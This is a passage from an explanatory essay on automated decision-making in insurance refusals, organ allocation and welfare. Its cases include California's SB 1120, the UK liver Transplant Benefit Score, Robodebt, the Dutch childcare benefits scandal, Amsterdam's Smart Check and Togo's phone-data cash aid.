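California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use software to review requests but does not let them use it to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data, which would rule out using a length-of-stay estimate alone as a limit.

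Several states passed comparable laws in 2025, and two of these took effect in 2026.

| Law | In effect | Rule on refusals for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, wholly or partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
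| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, using independent judgment |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because a physician could follow the software every time and add one sentence of reasoning. Arizona's rule comes closest to meaningful human control. A physician who signed refusals in batches would have trouble complying with it, though it sets no minimum review time. California already required a qualified clinician to make refusals before SB 1120, so the new law mainly adds rules about the software for insurers that were already complying.

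These laws also don't cover many of the people in the best-known cases. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. Federal law also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from most state insurance rules. Texas and Arizona now restrict refusals by software at private insurers, but a federal programme pays companies in both states to use software on Medicare patients, subject only to CMS's own requirement that a clinician review each refusal.

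### The insurers' case

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order more services. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, though she considers WISeR a failure. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Unnecessary injections and operations also carry risks for patients. Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes for employers, argues that reviewing elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can prevent harm as well as save money.

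UnitedHealth adds that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs and that CMS expects plans to review care. Someone has to do this reviewing, and software can approve a routine request in seconds. It also treats identical requests alike, whereas two doctors may not. If a program only approves claims and sends everything else to a person, its mistakes cost money but don't deprive anyone of treatment. A good forecast of when a patient will be ready to go home also helps her family prepare the house.

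The argument for controlling waste is the strongest of these, but it supports refusing only wasteful care, and neither UnitedHealth nor CMS has published evidence that most of the care these systems refuse is wasteful. The results from WISeR so far count against the argument from speed, because waits got longer.

### Signatures and incentives

A clinician who reads the file can prevent some harms. She may find that the request lacked a test result, or that a patient who looks ready for discharge lives alone up three flights of stairs. PxDx shows that a clinician's signature does little to protect patients if she has no time to read the file. The 1 per cent target suggests that employees must also be free to depart from the software's estimate, because the risk of discipline takes away some of the authority that human control requires.

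Other harms come from the incentive to refuse, and would continue if insurers switched off every algorithm. A Medicare Advantage plan gains when it pays for fewer days, whether a physician or a program ends the stay. The incentive can reverse when someone other than the insurer pays. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims in plans where the employers bear the cost, according to Emerson (2026) in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*. The courts have not settled either set of allegations, but together they suggest that who pays for approved care affects insurers' decisions.

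Requiring a clinician to sign refusals also doesn't help patients whose doctors stop requesting approval. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to WISeR. If part of the fall in injections came from doctors deciding that the paperwork wasn't worth it, their patients went without treatment even though no clinician had refused them.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* objects both to letting machines make treatment decisions and to basing those decisions on economic criteria. The state laws address only the first objection. Addressing the second means changing how reviewers are paid. Medicare could pay WISeR's contractors for each review, whatever the outcome, as it already does in effect with its regional contractors. It could also have independent physicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the error rate to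 within about five percentage points, a far better estimate than anyone could get from the 0.2 per cent of UnitedHealth's patients who appealed.

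## Formulas that rank patients for organs and intensive care

Organ transplants are the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep machines out of decisions about who gets care. A transplant service with one liver and two dying patients has to turn one away, whether a person or a machine chooses, whereas an insurer that stops paying for a nursing-home stay could have kept paying. Transplant services already rank patients by formula, partly because leaving the choice to human discretion went badly.

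### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, found a way to connect a patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly, so that people whose kidneys had failed could live for years. Seattle had far more patients than machines. Doctors first ruled out applicants who were medically unsuitable for dialysis, and a committee chose among the rest. *The Committee on Life and Death* (Kisner, 2021) lists its seven members as a surgeon, a minister, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a government worker and a lawyer.

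The committee weighed each applicant's age, sex, occupation, marital status, education, dependants, income, net worth and "future potential". It accepted Nancy Spaeth at 19 without meeting her. She remembers two days of psychological testing, and her mother had to see financial staff and social workers. The committee then read her file with the name blacked out. It accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable people it considered between 1962 and 1967, by one estimate in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*.

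*Life* magazine described the committee in November 1962, and critics accused its members of ranking people by social worth. The law professor Jesse Dukeminier and the psychiatrist David Sanders wrote in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

The members had everything that the Vatican says a machine lacks. They had consciences, knew that the people they rejected would die, and by most accounts found the work agonising. They still included net worth among their criteria. In their defence, the doctors had already applied the medical reasons for preferring one applicant to another, so the committee had to use something else or draw lots. In 1972 Congress made the choice unnecessary by extending Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure. This worked because money could buy more dialysis machines, but the supply of livers can't be increased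 in the same way.

### The UK liver score

Until 2018 a British donor's liver usually went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and doctors there gave it to one of their own patients, mostly according to need. In 2013 a working group set out to find a national system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Allen, Taylor and colleagues fitted one statistical model to survival on the list and another to survival after a transplant (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). They then simulated the results of ranking patients by each model alone and by a combination of the two. The combination became the Transplant Benefit Score, which the National Liver Offering Scheme has used since 20 March 2018.

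Under NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), software calculates a new score for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood levels of bilirubin and sodium, and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. A surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or refuse the liver for that patient, and may not give it to anyone else, even someone sicker.

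The score is the time a patient can expect to be alive during the next five years with this liver, minus the time they can expect to be alive during those years without a transplant. Nobody can score more than five years, even a patient who would live for another fifty. Take two invented patients:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive out of the next five, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.0 |
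| Expected years alive out of the next five, without it | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Score | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 35 − 5 = 30 | 15 − 1 = 14 |

The older patient ranks first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The calculation leaves out the younger patient's years from age 35 onwards.

There is a good argument for treating the 60-year-old before the 30-year-old. Without a transplant, the older patient may well die within a year, while the younger one will probably survive that long, so both could be saved if another suitable liver arrives by then. The argument fails if new patients with scores of 3.0 keep joining the list, because the younger patient then stays behind them until she too is close to death. She may spend those years too ill to work.

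Researchers in Edinburgh modelled the score with data from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard measures of severity, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same in both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. Almost all of the difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

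Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why. About 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so under the five-year cap nearly everyone's expected survival with a transplant is around 4.5 years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, even though its designers had promised to take account of what happens after one. They chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group had warned them in 2015 that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

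The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health-service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She found that no doctor could override the ranking and she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

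The health service replied that this was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score, and another 285 received them by other routes. These figures refute Trivedi's claim as he put it, but they don't show that younger patients were getting a fair share, which would depend on how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

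The score also went wrong for people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, reported that if two patients were otherwise identical, the software predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. For the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. This prediction probably arose because the designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using records from different sources. Each model could look sensible by itself, so the implausible result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. The agency updated the estimates in October 2022.

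Despite these faults, Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, without worse survival after transplants. The longer record is less impressive. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6 and 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. The rate was clearly lower than before in the best years but not in the worst, though the pandemic disrupted some of the years covered.

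Patients have kept pressing for changes. In April 2025 seven patient groups signed PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, which asked the agency to explain the calculation openly, look beyond five years, reconsider the effect of age and take account of quality of life. PSC is a disease of the bile ducts that often strikes people in their thirties. One patient wrote of existing rather than living during a wait of more than three years.

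A draft of the official review followed in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* reports that the draft recommended a simpler score based on need that does not use unadjusted age, a tool for calculating a patient's priority, and an appeals process. In December the agency's medical director announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). PSC Support had reason to worry about the pace, because some changes that the agency's advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

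### Kidney exchange

Software can increase the number of kidney transplants as well as determine who gets them. Many patients have a relative who is willing to give a kidney but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other pair's patient.

Suppose there are four patient-donor pairs, and the only possible swaps are A with B, B with C, and C with D. A coordinator might start by matching B with C because those patients have waited longest. That produces two transplants and leaves A and D without a match. Matching A with B and C with D produces four. With hundreds of pairs, and three-way cycles as well as swaps, nobody can find the best combination by hand. Keeping computers out of this task would mean fewer transplants.

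The software still has to choose between people when there is a tie. If pair D drops out, A can swap with B, or B can swap with C. Either way, two patients get kidneys and the patient in either A or C does not get one.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public how to break such ties. They first asked which facts about a patient it would be acceptable to use, and most people ruled out race. They then showed people pairs of invented patients who differed only in acceptable ways, asked which one should get the kidney, and used the answers to calculate a weight for each type of patient. In simulations, the order in which the weights ranked the patients mattered, but the exact size of the weights made little difference.

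A mild public preference can therefore have the same effect as a strong one. If 55 per cent of people favoured the patient in A and 45 per cent the patient in C, the rule would give A's patient the kidney every time the two tied, while a coin toss would give each an even chance. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused data from human subjects to model the disagreement between people instead of averaging it out. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in practice, because they thought doctors, policymakers, patients and donors would need to take part first.

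### Triage in the pandemic and on the battlefield

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals faced a choice between patients who needed the same intensive-care bed. Kisner reports that American doctors often had to improvise because they lacked clear ethical guidelines, which she says led to chaos and unnecessary suffering for patients and staff. Where states and hospitals did have protocols, many relied on the SOFA score, which a nurse can add up in a few minutes. It gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, depending on how badly each is failing.

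Simple scores go wrong too. In March 2020 NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, told doctors considering intensive care for adults to assess them with a nine-point frailty scale that geriatricians had designed for older people. A healthy 25-year-old with a learning disability who needed help with washing and dressing would have counted as frail. Disability groups objected, and within a week NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities. By contrast, patients had warned about the five-year cap on the liver score ten years before the official review. Pandemic pressure explains some of the difference in speed, but it also helped that anyone could read the frailty scale and see where a disabled relative would fall.

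The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has taken a different approach to triage with its programme In the Moment, which measures how trusted people tend to make decisions and builds software that shares those tendencies. The programme is based on the fact that two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same emergency, and often neither is simply wrong (DARPA, 2022). For example, one medic might use the last units of blood on the most badly wounded soldier, while another might keep them for casualties with a better chance of survival. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, who evaluate the programme, describe its aim in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* as AI that is aligned with expert decision-makers as well as competent.

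The contractor Kitware reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that in the first phase, which dealt with medical triage, its software matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned higher trust ratings than baseline models. Kitware built the software, so it is not a neutral source. In October 2025, British military medics took part in trials that tested whether people are more willing to delegate to a decision-maker, human or machine, that shares their priorities.

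Medics may well be more willing to hand decisions to software that decides as they do, but that is weak evidence that they should. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines the trust the programme seeks as a person's willingness to hand over difficult decisions. A medic who undervalues one kind of casualty would presumably trust software that does the same. The wounded soldier did not choose the medic or the settings, and two soldiers with identical wounds could get different treatment because their units tuned the software to different people. The programme takes disagreement between experts seriously, but someone still has to decide which expert the software should resemble.

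### Language models as allocators

No transplant service is known to let a language model rank its patients. Researchers have tested how models would do it, partly because people already ask models for medical and moral advice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several prominent models to choose between kidney patients, as earlier studies had asked people to do. The models weighed the patients' attributes very differently from people. They also almost never declined to choose, even when they could opt for a coin flip instead.

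The lack of coin flips matters as much as the different weights. A person who asks for a coin flip judges that neither patient has the better claim, which is sometimes right. A model that always picks one patient lets even a trivial difference decide who dies, and if many hospitals used the same model, the same kinds of patients would lose at all of them.

Dickerson and colleagues found that a little extra training on examples of human choices often brought the models closer to people, both in what they chose and in how readily they expressed indecision. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently without the extra training. But if a few examples can change whom a model favours, whoever picks them is setting a policy that nobody could discover by reading the model's instructions.

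It is also unclear which human answers the models should match. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests models on medical allocation, notes that people in the kidney studies disagreed widely and that individuals' answers were unstable. A model could therefore disagree with a person's answer one day and agree with the same person's answer a few days later. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) expressly declines to endorse using the models for real allocation, which it would leave to qualified professionals.

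### Who sets the weights, who sees them and who can appeal

Transplant clinicians control the British liver rules. NHSBT's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote to each liver centre and one to a representative for children, while health department officials attend without a vote. Patients had no vote under those terms. Laura Barton, the agency's programme manager, reported in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the end of 2025 it had recruited patient partners for every organ group and changed the rules so that meetings are valid only with patient partners present.

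Voting on a general policy does not give voters control over every number in it. The working group chose to maximise benefit, but the five-year cap, which did most to determine who benefited, came from a shortage of data. Michael Walzer argued that a ship's passengers, not its navigator, should choose the destination. Here the statisticians unintentionally made much of that choice. In the United States, developers of a kidney formula involved the public at length. Narayanan and colleagues think this exposed flaws and made the result more legitimate, but it took ten years, during which a much worse system stayed in use.

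Publishing the facts that go into a score doesn't make it transparent enough. NHSBT published its list, but readers could have studied every item without noticing the problem with what the score predicted. Meredith understood the problem when she found a web calculator, built by a team under the surgeon Ewen Harrison, and saw how the result changed with age. Patients can use a calculator like this without knowing statistics.

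Appeals are harder to design for organs than for insurance, because a patient who wins a higher place on the liver list moves ahead of people who were not at the hearing, while a successful appeal against an insurer takes care from no other named patient. There is also no time to argue once a liver has arrived, so the appeal has to come earlier and be about the score. American transplant programmes already do this by asking a national board for a different score when they believe a patient's score understates the urgency, as UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains. Britain has a national panel for patients who fall outside the criteria for joining the list, but it had no equivalent for a patient's place on the list when the review recommended one.

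### Ranking by machine and ranking by efficiency

People who dislike the liver score often conflate the Vatican's objection to machine decisions with its objection to allocation by efficiency. The British scheme makes the two easy to separate, because its software uses two lists and only one ranks patients by benefit. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult stage, the software picks a list at random, with a nine in ten chance of picking the benefit list. The other list ranks patients by waiting time. It is for people with "variant syndromes", conditions that can make life unbearable without putting the patient in much immediate danger.

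An objection to machine ranking as such applies to both lists, while an objection to ranking by efficiency applies only to the benefit list, even if surgeons calculated it by hand.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation in practice favours maximising total benefit, because total benefit is easier to calculate than what someone deserves. The argument has some merit, but waiting time and lotteries are even easier to calculate. Trivedi said that patients found the bias against the young especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease, while older people more often get it through drinking. But no committee wants to decide how many points a drinker should lose, and few people want to bring back the Seattle committee, which was willing to make judgments of that kind.

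Pursuing efficiency can bring back Seattle's criteria. If married or wealthy patients survive longer after a transplant, a score that maximises survival will favour them once someone adds marital status or income to the data. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers adding forecasts of patients' behaviour, and gives greater total benefit as the main advantage. The objection to efficiency is therefore serious even when the predictions are accurate. People have to decide which facts a score may not use, as Freedman's respondents did with race, and accept that it will save somewhat fewer years of life as a result.

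A rule that makes no predictions can also treat the young badly. Until December 2026, British children ranked below adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Children waited five times as long as adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). After pressure from doctors and families, the NHS announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

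The case against machine ranking itself is weaker, but the liver scheme offers some support for keeping human discretion alongside the formula. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, rather than donors declared brain-dead, still go to a centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. They made up about a quarter of British liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline, because doctors have used it to help patients whom the score leaves waiting, and wants to keep it until a new score has proved fair. But the doctors can compare only the patients at their own centre, so someone sicker in another city may lose out. These livers also fail about twice as often as the others, so comparing survival after the two kinds of transplant would not show which way of choosing recipients is better.

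## Automated decisions on welfare benefits and cash aid

Two of the best-known failures of automated government are welfare systems, one Dutch and one Australian, which the authorities used to take back money from people who had already received it. Togo used more elaborate software in 2020 to hand out money, with better results. Welfare can look safer to automate than organ allocation because most benefits go to everyone who qualifies, so a welfare office rarely has to choose between two people, and if it wrongly turns someone down it can usually pay them later.

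### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3 per cent for high-income households up to 96 per cent for low-income ones. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model". It gave each claimant a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim was to be wrong or fraudulent (Eychenne, *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that learned partly from experience. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores.

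Any parent who lives legally in the country and works or studies can claim the benefit, whatever their citizenship. Citizenship could only have been useful as an input because it was a proxy for something else, such as difficulty with Dutch forms, and it raised the score even of a foreign parent who had filled in everything correctly. Amnesty International calls this racial profiling. Even if foreign parents did make more mistakes on average, an office that wanted correct forms could have used the same prediction to offer them help.

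The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family. An official then reviewed the file by hand, but could not see which facts had produced the score. Parents had to send more evidence of their entitlement, and when they asked what was missing, the tax authorities refused to tell them. Eychenne describes how the tax office summoned Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband in 2014 and, when they supplied their papers, only demanded more. Then the benefit stopped and the office asked for thousands of euros back.

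The reviewing official could label a parent a fraudster for even a small mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authorities also assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Those parents could not repay in instalments.

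Suppose two families each spend €9,000 on childcare, both forget one signature, and an official labels both as fraudsters. The poorer family has received 96 per cent of the cost, or €8,640, and the richer one 33.3 per cent, or €2,997. Both must repay all of it. The poorer family owes nearly three times as much and must pay at once, while the richer family can pay in instalments because its debt is under the €3,000 limit.

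Nobody has an exact count of the victims. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Some had lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

It is harder to say how much of this the model caused. Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the scandal and gives no figure for how many of the 42,000 it selected. The recovery rules would have ruined a family even if the office had picked it at random. The tax authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their detection methods, which gave them a reason to find fraud whether or not it existed.

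Human review gave families little protection here, because the official who could have cleared a family did not know why the model had flagged it and worked for an office that needed the money.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared those reports with tax records. The tax records gave yearly income, so the department divided it by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight, as Information Age explains. If that was more than the person had reported, the system raised a debt against them.

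Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. The system divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rate), earnings of A$1,000 reduce it to zero. The system therefore bills her for all 13 payments, or A$6,500, even though she owes nothing.

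Averaging also understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked. But she claimed no benefit then, so that error doesn't offset the other one.

Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. She told the royal commission that the mistake was "really obvious". Uneven income like hers was typical. An analysis for the commission, which Austaxpolicy republished, found that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and at most 10 per cent of parents. An unstable income doesn't always lead to a false debt, but the method was reliable only for the few people whose income was steady.

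About 526,000 people received debt notices. The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). People borrowed money or emptied their pension savings to pay. Some went without food, and some died by suicide.

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, points out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission described a set of business rules that could not depart from specified actions. A law that barred only AI from benefit decisions would not have stopped Robodebt. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, for example, says the definition of AI should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. Data-protection law uses the broader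 term "automated processing", which covers both neural networks and simple arithmetic such as dividing by 26.

In Robodebt, too, people set a rule and a machine applied it. That arrangement can be reasonable, but here the rule contradicted the law, because entitlement depended on each fortnight's income. Sun summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A clerk with Amato's file might well have noticed that she had been a student for only half the year. But a clerk told by a manager to accept the averages would still have approved the debt, and the commission heard that senior officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

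The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a consistent legal framework, a clear way to seek review, and a body able to audit the systems. It also wanted departments to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt quickly, because anyone who had done irregular work could see the error by reading the rule.

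The government has moved faster on compensation than on the framework. In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly collected. In September parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced the benefits of victims still receiving them.

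An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed on automation. It described a newer system in which a tribunal that finds a decision wrong can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is accurate, people can appeal, but no person ever makes the decision. However, Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

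### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find faults in a larger share of the applications it did investigate, and avoid bias. It also gave its code and documents to journalists who asked for them. By contrast, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

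Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that scored welfare applications using 15 facts about the applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. It was a type of model that lets people see how each fact changes the score. The model could not reject anyone, but an application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

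The city trained it on past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Investigators checked the flagged cases. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
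| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

Three of these rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The third suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both readings are correct. If faulty applications are more common in one group than another, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters. Amsterdam chose the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. (The investigators did judge more of the non-Dutch applications to be faulty, but the city admitted that such judgments were subjective.)

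Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not. This removed most of the gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure. However, the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew, which no one had intended.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations went up instead of down, and they were about as likely to find something as under the manual process. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

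Investigations probably increased because the model overestimated how common wrongdoing was. More than half of the files in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. A higher cutoff could have corrected for this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part, since the data covered only three months of applications.

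Accounts differ on why the city stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports attributes the decision to weak performance and the return of bias. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, says the pilot did well on its chosen measures and that the city council ended it over concerns like those of the Participatieraad, a council representing the people most affected. The Participatieraad had objected to the use of personal data as well as to bias, so a more accurate model would have addressed only part of its complaint.

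Bias remained in Amsterdam's welfare investigations after the city ended Smart Check. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men and, unlike the first model, had been somewhat more lenient toward non-Dutch applicants. The city knows this only because it measured the bias in its caseworkers' decisions to compare it with the software's.

### Phone records and cash in Togo

In April 2020, a lockdown in Togo had stopped many people from working. The government wanted to send them money but didn't know who was poor, because it had no register of household incomes and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. Its cash aid programme, Novissi, first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital who had listed an informal occupation when they registered to vote.

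*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes how the programme then expanded to the countryside. Software estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of the country from satellite images, and the government chose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Interviewers then surveyed nearly 9,000 phone subscribers about their possessions and living conditions. A machine-learning program matched their answers with their phone use, then estimated how poor every other subscriber was. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), phone companies record who calls whom, when and for how long, which mast carries the call, and how much mobile money people send.

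The budget covered 29 per cent of people in those cantons. Aiken and colleagues therefore asked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss:

| Method | Missed, out of every 100 who should qualify |
|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53 |
| Best possible choice of occupations | 59 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 |
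| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68 |
| Random choice | 70 |
| Informal workers, the programme's first rule | 78 |

The phone model was the best method available, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The rule about informal workers, which officials wrote and anyone could understand, would have done worse than a lottery in these cantons. A full register of households would probably have beaten the phone model, but Togo did not have one and could not build one during a pandemic.

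The advantage is also less certain than the table suggests. The survey didn't measure consumption, so the researchers judged every method against a formula that uses survey answers and captures only about half of the variation in consumption. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, which did have consumption data, the phone model missed 50 in 100, while paying farm workers, which requires no phone records, missed 48.

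The researchers calculated that every targeting method would do more good than dividing the money equally if the government chose the right number of recipients, because an extra dollar helps a very poor person more. They assumed a budget of US$4 million and 154,238 registrants. Equal shares would be about US$26 each, while paying only 29 per cent of registrants would give each recipient about US$89.

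Most of the eligible people who missed out did so before the model assessed them. Of 100 eligible people, about 40 tried to register. Registration took four attempts on average and required some reading, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, or about 29 people. The model would then select about 14 of them. These estimates treat the steps as independent, which is not quite true. They suggest that about 71 people missed out before the model was applied and about 15 because it did not select them, so more effective radio advertising might have helped more than improving the model.

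Sex discrimination could also arise before the model assessed anyone, because people without access to a phone could not be paid. Only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. An audit of the algorithm alone would have revealed almost none of this discrimination, because the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

Later results have been mixed. When the data or the model was 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly eliminating the model's advantage over choosing recipients by district. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that accuracy also varied between regions of Togo. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone data identified the poorest households in Afghanistan nearly as well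 as surveys did. Given one household that qualified and one that did not, the phone model ranked the two correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a survey of possessions, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026).

The Togo researchers ran a randomised trial of Novissi and found that the payments improved people's food security and mental health. The same kind of phone-based prediction could not detect these improvements. Phone records seem to be useful for identifying people who have long been poor but much worse for identifying people whose circumstances have just changed, which is an important weakness in an emergency.

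An error rate of 53 per cent would be intolerable in a system that accused people of fraud. It was easier to accept in Togo because people wrongly left out were no worse off than before the programme, whereas people wrongly assessed under Robodebt got a bill. Still, a family left out during a lockdown may go hungry. The governments' incentives also differed. Togo had a fixed sum to give away and saved nothing by excluding a particular villager, while Australia's government introduced Robodebt as a budget measure to raise money.

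### What European law requires

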